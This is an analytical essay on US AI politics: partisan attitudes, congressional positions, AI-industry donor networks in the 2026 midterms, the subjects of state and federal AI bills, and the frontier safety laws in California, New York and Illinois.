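So Republicans may accept strong rules when no established industry fights them and the experts seem neutral. Four cases can't settle this, because the Colorado bills differed in several ways. The insurance bill was about racial discrimination, applied to private business and faced organised opponents, and any of these could have caused the party-line vote. The researchers also chose only bills that passed, so they couldn't observe any that failed because the parties disagreed.

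If the pattern holds, advocates of frontier safety laws have some advantages. Loss of control is a new problem with no history of party conflict, and many academics are willing to testify about it. But the industry these laws would regulate is much better organised than Clearview AI was in 2022.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A slightly later study gave some reason to expect the parties to converge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

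| "AI should be regulated by the government" | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Partisan gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap halved in a year, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant in the researchers' full analysis. Different officials answered each year, so the surveys don't show how many changed their minds.

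Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of AI, including more surveillance, more misinformation and fewer jobs, but they differed more about policy. Republicans were less supportive of bias audits in hiring, stronger antitrust rules and rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", although 72% of all officials supported the last of these. The two parties apparently shared similar worries but disagreed about how much the government should do. This is better evidence for the first link in the chain than the comparison of Pew and Fox polls, because the same people were asked about both their expectations and their policy views.

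These figures describe officials' views in the past. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and most expected not to have to make any in the following few years. Views based on so little information could easily have changed once national leaders took sides.

### How members of Congress talk about AI

By 2026, party leaders had largely taken sides. In 2024, all 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on a House task force had endorsed its 85 recommendations on AI. Around June 2026, a journalist at the news outlet NOTUS collected public statements and bills from as many members of Congress as possible and sorted 256 members by attitude to AI. (The published party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive and fewer than 15% critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and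 fewer than 15% positive.

The share of critics therefore differs by about 45 points between the parties, a wider gap than in any of the voter polls described earlier. If voters follow their leaders, the gap among voters should grow. AP-NORC's 22-point gap in September is consistent with this, but pollsters would need to ask the same question over several years to be sure.

NOTUS acknowledges that the sorting was subjective. The journalist counted sponsors of the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect state AI laws, as probably critical. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, counted as probably positive after writing in favour of faster permits for AI infrastructure. Lee might still support audits of frontier models, because permits for power lines have little to do with testing models. The labels describe general attitudes to AI and are a poor guide to views on catastrophic risk.

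The database also covers fewer than half of the 535 members, and those who have spoken about AI may have firmer views than the rest. NOTUS emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and the journalist changed some labels in response.

The journalist had at first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press staff replied that "critical" was too simple. Rep. Dave Min had said earlier in the year that he feared a "revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI. After the email, he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" along with its challenges, and NOTUS moved him to "mixed". Only one Republican staff member asked for a change, from "mixed" to "very positive".

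Twelve members are 9% of the Democrats in the database, so without the changes almost 70% would have been critical, rather than 60%. The original statements may be a better guide to what these members believe, and the corrections to what they are willing to defend in public. The corrections seem more relevant for forecasting votes, and they suggest that Democrats in Congress are less committed to opposing the industry than Republicans are to supporting it.

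Pramila Jayapal, a leading progressive in the House, says in NOTUS's *Progressives Bet AI Anxiety Will Win Them Elections* that spending by AI companies worries many progressive members, while their constituents are furious about data centres. Some Democrats are also cautious about regulating AI because they fear falling behind China, and Dave Vorland's report on the "techlash trap" advises Democrats not to antagonise companies that voters like.

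Even Democrats who campaign against the AI industry seldom mention catastrophe. In the Michigan Senate primary, Mallory McMorrow talked about job losses, data centres, children's safety online and prices set by AI, and her opponent Abdul El-Sayed proposed terms for data centres. In Maine, Graham Platner promised limits on surveillance. The Working Families Party, a smaller party to the left of the Democrats, wanted to halt data centres and guarantee jobs for people replaced by AI. Of the candidates NOTUS describes, only Alex Bores of New York made his work on AI safety laws a main theme.

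### From 99–1 to a party dispute

Votes in Congress look less partisan than speeches. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). House Republicans had proposed the moratorium. The House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which blocks the publication of intimate images without consent, including those made with AI.

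The vote by 99 senators left states free to pass AI laws but put no duty on any company, so it is weak evidence that those senators would support AI regulation in future. A conservative who distrusts Washington could have voted that way, and so could a senator who wanted a shorter moratorium. According to NOTUS, critics had attacked the proposed moratorium so widely that Senate Republicans seemed to have almost no choice.

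Preemption soon returned in other forms. Most of these dates come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026):

- On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
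- On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt certain state laws for three years.
- On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.
- On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.
- On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

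Reactions to the June draft help test whether a coalition that favours regulation puts catastrophic risk first. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes the draft as an all-hands approach to governing AI. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. They objected to the three-year freeze on state laws.

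Much of the coalition turned down compulsory audits of frontier developers because it wouldn't accept the preemption of state laws that came with them. This may have been reasonable. States already had consumer protections, whereas nobody knew how well the audits would work, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. The refusal may also have been worthwhile, since Trahan's November outline combines audits with protection for stricter state laws. But the outline isn't law, and if Senate Republicans or Trump block it, the coalition will have given up a weaker bill and gained nothing.

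The FRONTIER Act is narrower than most arguments about preemption suggest. It applies only to developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The Act would therefore restrict states mainly in matters close to catastrophic risk and leave them free to act on many everyday harms.

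Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would divide the work similarly. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia wants states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposes the three-year clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

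Industry groups want one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Its chief executive argues more persuasively that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small companies.

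### Who sponsors the bills

The sponsors of federal AI bills don't divide neatly by party. Bernie Sanders, an independent, sponsors both the proposed ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres. The FRONTIER Act and the bill to let people sue over hacking by AI agents each began with one Democratic and one Republican sponsor.

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican behind that hacking bill, is the most prominent exception to his party's light-touch approach to AI. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, and the GUARD Act, which would keep companion chatbots away from minors. NOTUS also names Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as a Republican who has made AI regulation a priority. If fewer than 15% of the 118 Republicans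 in its database are critical of AI, that is at most 17 people.

That small group could matter because a bill backed by all 56 Democrats in the incoming Senate would need four Republican votes to reach 60. Hawley and Blackburn could provide two of them on a bill they liked, although a senator who wants rules on chatbots might not want audits of frontier models.

Limits on chip exports have more bipartisan support than any frontier safety bill. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. As introduced, the bill would give Congress a chance to block certain sales of advanced chips to China (Kasanmascheff (2026), *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). House leaders of both parties later supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, after a scandal about the head of Nvidia and a woman whom American officials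 suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

These limits could slow some developers of frontier models, so they have some relevance to catastrophic risk. But supporters of the limits mostly want to keep the United States ahead of China, and people with that aim may well oppose slowing American companies. The limits have made progress without relying on a general preference for regulation.

After the midterms, Democrats began to argue about which committees should write AI laws. John Hickenlooper proposed a special Senate committee, and Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee with the House. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel to protect their own jurisdictions. This is an example of the fourth trigger, the policy area, operating within one party. A committee on consumer protection would probably treat AI as a consumer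 issue, and a bill on loss of control might not clearly belong to any committee.

### Two networks of donors

The largest political network funded by the AI industry, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It copied the cryptocurrency group Fairshake, which rewarded allies in both parties and punished opponents. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. It also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements on issues without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

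Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, lead it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has given millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that the money isn't used in elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. So part of the money for stricter rules comes from a company that would have to follow them, as we would expect from Yandle's theory. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose the industry's candidates.

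AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed official records and found that, by the end of October, the two large networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general election races.

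The networks have separate arms for each party, which makes them look more balanced than some of their donors are. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. Elon Musk spent about $224 million to help Republicans in Texas. These sums include money given for reasons other than AI, but Democrats could easily conclude from them that the industry sides with Republicans.

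The table shows some of the main races. The figures come from Stan, from Miller and colleagues, and from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D), New York, House primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against; Public First: about $15 million for | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina, House primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for | Won |
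| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida, House | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for, in the primary | Won |
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group: $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana, House | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for; Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina, House | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for | Lost |
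| Jimmy Gomez (D), California, House | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |

Money for AI safety doesn't always help the left. In Foushee's primary, it supported her over Nida Allam, the more progressive candidate.

### Alex Bores's primary

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June attracted more AI money than any other race. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about 42% of their total primary spending. Stan's figures for the two sides add up to about $23 million.

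Bores finished second, but his loss doesn't prove that the industry can remove a legislator who regulates it. His supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future, and he might have lost even without the industry's spending. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will have a member who says he wants it, and the industry's money at most changed who that member is.

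The campaign may still have worked as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that the network wanted to frighten lawmakers away from the subject, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If so, the most important effects would be bills that nobody introduced, which election results don't show. Jayapal's remarks about her colleagues are some evidence of this, though she has her own reasons for blaming the industry.

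### Why the November results are hard to interpret

In November, many Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas and Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate from Ohio after both appealed to voters' unease about the buildings. Manny Rutinel, who centred his campaign on his support for AI laws in the Colorado legislature, won a House seat. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she had called "Data Center Darline". In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win.

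Attacking data centres probably helped Democratic candidates, but we can't tell from the results how much. Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in places where AI was hardly an issue, and many of their voters wanted to vote against Trump. Candidates who attacked data centres usually also talked about prices, corruption and health care. In Texas, for example, we can't know how Hinojosa would have done without mentioning data centres.

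One better method is to compare how results changed from the previous election. Suppose Republicans with AI industry money did 12 points worse than their party had in the same seats two years earlier, and other Republicans did 11 points worse. The national swing would then explain nearly all of the drop, and the money or the issue would explain at most 1 point. This could be true even if every funded candidate lost.

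Even that comparison is unfair, because the networks chose which candidates to fund, and those candidates differed from the others to begin with. The $4.8 million for Graham arrived in the last weeks, as a seat that Republicans had thought safe came into danger. It came because she was in trouble, so her defeat is poor evidence that the money hurt her. Leading the Future's wins are also poor evidence that its money helped, because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway.

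The Republican losses are more informative. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had mainly punished candidates for being close to the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. The tally doesn't compare their margins, but it suggests that belonging to the president's party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI.

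A conjoint experiment like the one in the seven-country study, but with invented candidates instead of invented rules, could isolate the effect of AI policy more directly. It should separate opposition to data centres from support for audits of frontier models, since real campaigns tended to combine these positions or leave them out. Voters in an experiment don't face months of advertising, so the results would still estimate what could happen in an election rather than what did.

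Politicians have to act on their own reading of the election before anyone runs such an experiment. Brad Carson, the Democrat who helps lead Public First, thinks the results will force candidates of both parties to be critical of technology companies in 2028. Leading the Future, which ended the cycle with just over $20 million, says it will keep spending. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. If legislators agree with him, more Democrats may accept the label "critical". But most of the winning campaigns were about data centres, and a new member can keep a promise about data centres without voting on rules for frontier models.

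## Which harms AI bills and laws address

US legislators have written many rules about AI, but most don't apply to frontier models. In 2025, state legislatures passed 136 of the 1,136 AI bills before them, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). Other AI bills change criminal codes, pay for workforce training or set up task forces.

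### State bills by subject

The number of AI bills depends on which kinds are counted. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 in 2025. It focused on bills that could affect companies that build or use AI, so it left out criminal statutes, bills on elections or public education, and bills that mention AI only in passing. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counted 260 by late June, including bills on elections and on sexual images.

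| Subject | Share in Gluck and colleagues' count | Share in Dawson and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent, or of children | Left out | 20% |
| Election deepfakes and advertisements | Left out | 13% |
| Government's own use of AI | 14.6% | 8% |
| Automated decisions and "high-risk" AI | 11.7% | 11% |
| Generative AI (in the second count, only its transparency) | 10.9% | 12% |
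| Employment | 9.6% | 5% |
| Health | 8.8% | 5% |
| AI safety | 5.4% | Not listed |
| Chatbots | 3.8% | Not listed |
| Frontier or foundation models | 2.9% | Not listed |

The categories closest to catastrophic risk, AI safety and frontier or foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), together make up 8.3% of the bills Gluck and colleagues counted. The share about catastrophic risk is probably lower, because "safety" can cover many lesser harms. If the bills Gluck and colleagues left out were all about other matters, fewer than 2% of MultiState's 1,136 bills were mainly about catastrophic risk. Dawson and colleagues list no such category among their main themes, though about a quarter of their bills fall outside those themes.

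Democrats introduced 173 of the 260 bills studied by Dawson and colleagues and more than 75% of the 210 studied by Gluck and colleagues. Democrats generally favour regulation, so this fits the idea that AI regulation appeals to coalitions that do. But Republicans introduced nearly 41% of the bills that became law, so a Republican bill was at least twice as likely to pass as a Democratic one. The Republican share of enacted bills was closer to 75% before California enacted a large group of laws late in the year. Republican bills more often dealt with liability protections and the government's own use of AI, and may have been easier to pass because they required less of companies.

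State AI laws covered different subjects in 2026, but still rarely addressed frontier models. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 a year earlier. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user. Brennen mentions only one enacted provision on frontier developers, Connecticut's protection for their employees who report wrongdoing, although Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill.

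### Which risks federal documents mention

A more detailed classification of federal documents uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, orders and standards that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains. The archive held several hundred documents at its launch, according to *Introducing AGORA* (2024), and has since grown to about 1,000, most of them American. It includes only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI, so a general ban on biological weapons wouldn't count, even though it covers people who use AI to make one.

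*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the 684 federal documents in the archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. The lowest score meant that the document didn't mention the risk, and the middle score meant that it mentioned the risk briefly, without specific measures. To get the top score, a document had to describe clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

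| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
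| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Three of these risks are close to catastrophic risk: dangerous capabilities, mass harm, and AI pursuing its own goals. Between 48 and 98 documents, or 7% to 14% of the total, have detailed measures on at least one of them. We can only give a range because one document can cover several of these risks, so adding the figures could count it more than once.

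Some of these documents must be about lesser dangers, because the category that covers mass harm also covers ordinary cyberattacks and weapons. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents, so many of the passages on weapons may be about the armed forces. The category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals, which only 10 documents cover in detail.

Even so, catastrophic risk gets more attention in these documents than election campaigns would suggest. More documents have detailed measures on weapons and mass harm than on discrimination, and hardly any have detailed measures on jobs or the environment, which voters care about a great deal. Hung and colleagues think risks get more attention when they match established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security. If so, advocates may find it easier to present catastrophic risk as a matter of national security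 than as something entirely new.

### How far to trust the coding

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that its researchers chose the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That test could catch a model that misread everything, but six documents are too few to measure errors on rare subjects. Only about one federal document in 18 mentions AI pursuing its own goals, so the test may not have included any such document.

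A small error rate can distort the count for a rare category. If the model wrongly gave the top score to 1% of the 674 documents without detailed measures on AI pursuing its own goals, it would produce about 7 false entries, which would be most of the 10 documents in that category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project with CSET, reports errors in this direction, finding that the model tended to score documents as covering a risk when they contained governance-related language.

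The coding seems least reliable for "governance failure". An early version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to rely on it, because the model did not interpret the term well enough. Yet Hung and colleagues found detailed measures on this risk in 107 documents, more than for any other risk. The *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on the archive as of March 2026, describes a systematic validation as still in progress. Until that is finished, the figures are good enough to distinguish common subjects from rare ones, but not to rank the rare ones.

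### Why a count is a poor measure of protection

Even if every document were coded perfectly, a count would be hard to interpret because it weights all documents equally. Hung and colleagues' count gives a presidential order on AI the same weight as a section of a flood-forecasting bill that sets up hydrology research fellowships at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research topic. The archive also mixes enacted laws with bills that never came to a vote.

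Counting laws can also understate how much they address catastrophic risk, since two laws on frontier developers can protect against it more than a hundred that require a notice beside a chatbot. California and New York enacted their laws on frontier developers in 2025, when states passed 159 AI laws by Brennen's count. The two laws are only 1.3% of that total, but a leading developer is unlikely to give up customers in both states, so they probably reach almost every company that could build a catastrophically dangerous model in the United States.

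Scoring laws by strength helps, but the average can also mislead. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates 21 laws, standards and company policies on 29 risks. A score of 0 means that the text doesn't address the risk, and 3 means that it contains both measures and enforcement. The average was 0.64, and enforcement was almost absent. A law that fully dealt with loss of control and did nothing else would average 3/29, or about 0.1, while a declaration that named all 29 risks without doing anything about them would average 1. More usefully, the post found that companies' own policies, which nobody can enforce, covered frontier risks best.

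### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 205, which IAPP's *US state AI legislation* calls the first major law on commercial AI to apply across industries. Its subject was algorithmic discrimination, where software treats people unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It applied to AI systems that are a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", for example about a job, a place at school or a government service. The main duties were these:

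- Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, as Built In reports.
- Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to be open about them and monitor them.
- Consumers gained a right to an explanation of AI's role in a decision about them.

If a Denver warehouse had used software to rank job applicants, a woman it turned down could have asked what part the software played. The developer would have had to consider beforehand whether the software ranked women unfairly.

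Industry and free-market groups objected that such broad laws would stifle innovation and make the United States less competitive. Critics also compared them to the EU's AI Act, but civil society groups replied that Colorado's law was much narrower and resembled the Act mostly in definitions and structure. A more practical problem is that the developer of a general-purpose model may not know who will use it to rank applicants, so it is hard to say what the developer should have foreseen.

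Some of the law's supporters had doubts about it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, publicly expressed hesitation when he signed it. In 2025 its original sponsor joined other senators in proposing amendments, but the session ended without a vote on them. Lawmakers then delayed the law's start date, originally 1 February 2026, and in the 2026 session they replaced the law with SB 189.

Brennen describes the replacement as a significant reduction in the law's scope, and as the leading example of a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in the states. The legislature was still interested in AI, which Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Summary of 2026 Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026) calls a strong priority that year.

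Other states had mostly declined to follow Colorado. Bills modelled closely on its SB 205 died in committee in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one. Connecticut's senate cut a broad bill down to little more than transparency requirements, but it still didn't become law.

Colorado is a discouraging case for the third link, whether coalitions pass such measures when they hold power. In a state with a Democratic governor, legislators passed SB 205, a strong law on a subject the left cares about, and then weakened it. But SB 205 covered employers, schools and many other ordinary users of AI, so it had opponents in every district. A frontier safety law applies to developers that are richer than the average Colorado employer, but there are only a handful of them.

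SB 205 required almost nothing on catastrophic risk. It could have applied to a frontier developer whose model helped an employer choose staff, but only with respect to discrimination. It would not have required the same developer to test whether a model could break into a power company's computers, have an outsider audit its safety plans, or tell the state if the model escaped control. SB 189 narrowed SB 205's duties, and Brennen's survey of frontier measures in 2026 includes none from Colorado.

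### Chatbots, deepfakes and data centres

Laws on companion chatbots have been much more popular. California and New York passed the first in 2025. Brennen counts six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control that passed chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026. Most require a warning that the chatbot isn't human, some protection against self-harm and, for minors, protection against sexual content. Republicans have tended to want stricter age checks and more parental oversight.

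These laws regulate the products children use, not how the underlying models are trained. A California bill, still under consideration in July 2026, comes closest to addressing frontier safety. It would require companies to assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it. A company that assessed the risk of self-harm would at least have staff and a procedure for stopping a release, but it would still lack tests for dangerous capabilities.

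Deepfake bans usually punish the person who publishes a fake image or video. They protect people from sexual abuse and voters from deception, but they give developers little reason to make frontier models safer. Rules on labelling AI-generated material can require more of AI companies. A Massachusetts bill would have made companies use a red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to check whether anyone could easily remove their watermarks, and report the results to the state's attorney general. Watermarking has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a frontier safety law might require similar testing and reporting.

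Laws on data centres could do more about catastrophic risk, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. But most of the 28 that states passed by July 2026 change who pays for data centres or who oversees them. Oklahoma's law, for example, aims to make operators cover the costs they impose on the electricity system, and Idaho's limits where they can get cooling water. Dozens of cities have paused construction, but no state had by July. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium bill, and New York's bill was awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul.

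As with the local ballot measures, developers can respond to a state moratorium by building elsewhere. Suppose a state blocks 1,000 megawatts of data centres and developers build 900 of those megawatts in other states. The country loses 100 megawatts, and that may reduce ordinary cloud services rather than frontier model training. If many large states acted together, some construction might go abroad, perhaps to places with weaker rules.

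### Do other AI laws help with catastrophic risk?

Optimists think ordinary AI laws prepare states for harder ones, because officials learn how the technology works, companies get used to inspection, and legislators gain a statute they can extend. Others think each new law on deepfakes or chatbots uses up time and political goodwill needed for frontier safety. Nobody appears to have followed states over time to see which effect is larger, so the evidence is indirect.

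The evidence on expertise is rather weak. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 of these had published reports. The reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they usually discussed briefly and vaguely. The paper also cites earlier research finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have caused this, or states that were already keen to regulate may have been more likely to create one. Either way, consumer protection is quite different from testing frontier models.

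The argument that legislators can extend existing statutes has more support. Gluck and colleagues found that no state passed a new stand-alone law on high-risk AI in 2025, but that several strengthened their rules by amending existing laws. It may be easier to add a duty to an existing AI law than to pass a new one. If so, legislators could later add a clause on dangerous capabilities to a law that requires risk assessments for chatbots. However, Colorado used an amendment to weaken its rules.

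MultiState counted 635 AI bills in 2024, of which 99 became law. In 2025, there were 79% more bills but only 37% more laws, and the share that passed fell from about 16% to 12%. This may be a sign that legislatures have limited time for AI, but the extra bills may also have been weaker or copied from one another. If the failed bills were mostly duplicates, competition for legislators' time would matter less for frontier safety.

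Federal pressure could make the competition for attention worse. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws named child safety and data-centre infrastructure among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Brennen suspects that this encouraged legislators to work on those subjects, but acknowledges that both would probably have drawn attention anyway. A legislator who wants to pass an AI law without risking a federal lawsuit now has a reason to choose chatbots over frontier models.

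Colorado's law may also have reduced goodwill towards frontier safety. The Institute for Family Studies reports that the Trump administration defended preemption by pointing to "woke" state laws, and that its examples included Colorado's AI Act and New York's law on frontier models. Colorado's law, which targets discrimination, thus helped opponents describe New York's law, which targets catastrophic risk, as part of a left-wing programme. The effect may be small, since the administration has consistently opposed state rules on frontier models for other reasons.

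California and New York passed both chatbot laws and frontier safety laws in 2025, so one kind of law didn't prevent the other there. But both states are unusual in having large Democratic majorities, and California also has much of the AI industry. The eight Republican-controlled states that passed chatbot laws in 2026 would be a better test of whether chatbot laws make frontier safety laws more likely. None of them had passed a frontier safety law by July. If chatbot laws do have this effect, some of these states are likely to consider one in their next few sessions.

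## Frontier safety laws: who passed them and what they require

California, New York and Illinois have the only comprehensive frontier safety laws in the United States, and Democrats controlled all three states when the laws passed. This fits titotal's forecast. But one Democratic governor vetoed the strictest bill and another rewrote the next strictest, while many Republican legislators in New York and Illinois voted for their states' bills. Tam's *United States* describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

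### California's veto and the law that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

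Supporters of the bill included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May, but nine senators voted against the final version in August.

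Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it singled out large, expensive models when small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of a computing threshold, but it doesn't explain the veto very well, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold.

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener. According to *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025), legislators narrowed its scope and worked with the governor's office and large companies to address the industry's concerns. Anthropic supported it in the final stages, and OpenAI and Meta were mildly positive. Chamber of Progress still warned that it would discourage startups, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could strengthen the largest companies. Andreessen Horowitz's concern fits Stigler's theory,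 but most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so startups are exempt from them.

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* sets out what those large developers must do:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments;
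- send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office.

Smaller developers of frontier models have to provide only the incident reports and a basic report on each model. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, require outside audits or require developers to be able to shut a model down.

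SB 53 therefore lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends this as a way to learn about AI risks before legislators set detailed rules that may soon be outdated. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Approval from a free-market institute suggests that people wary of regulation can accept a law against catastrophic risk if it mainly requires disclosure.

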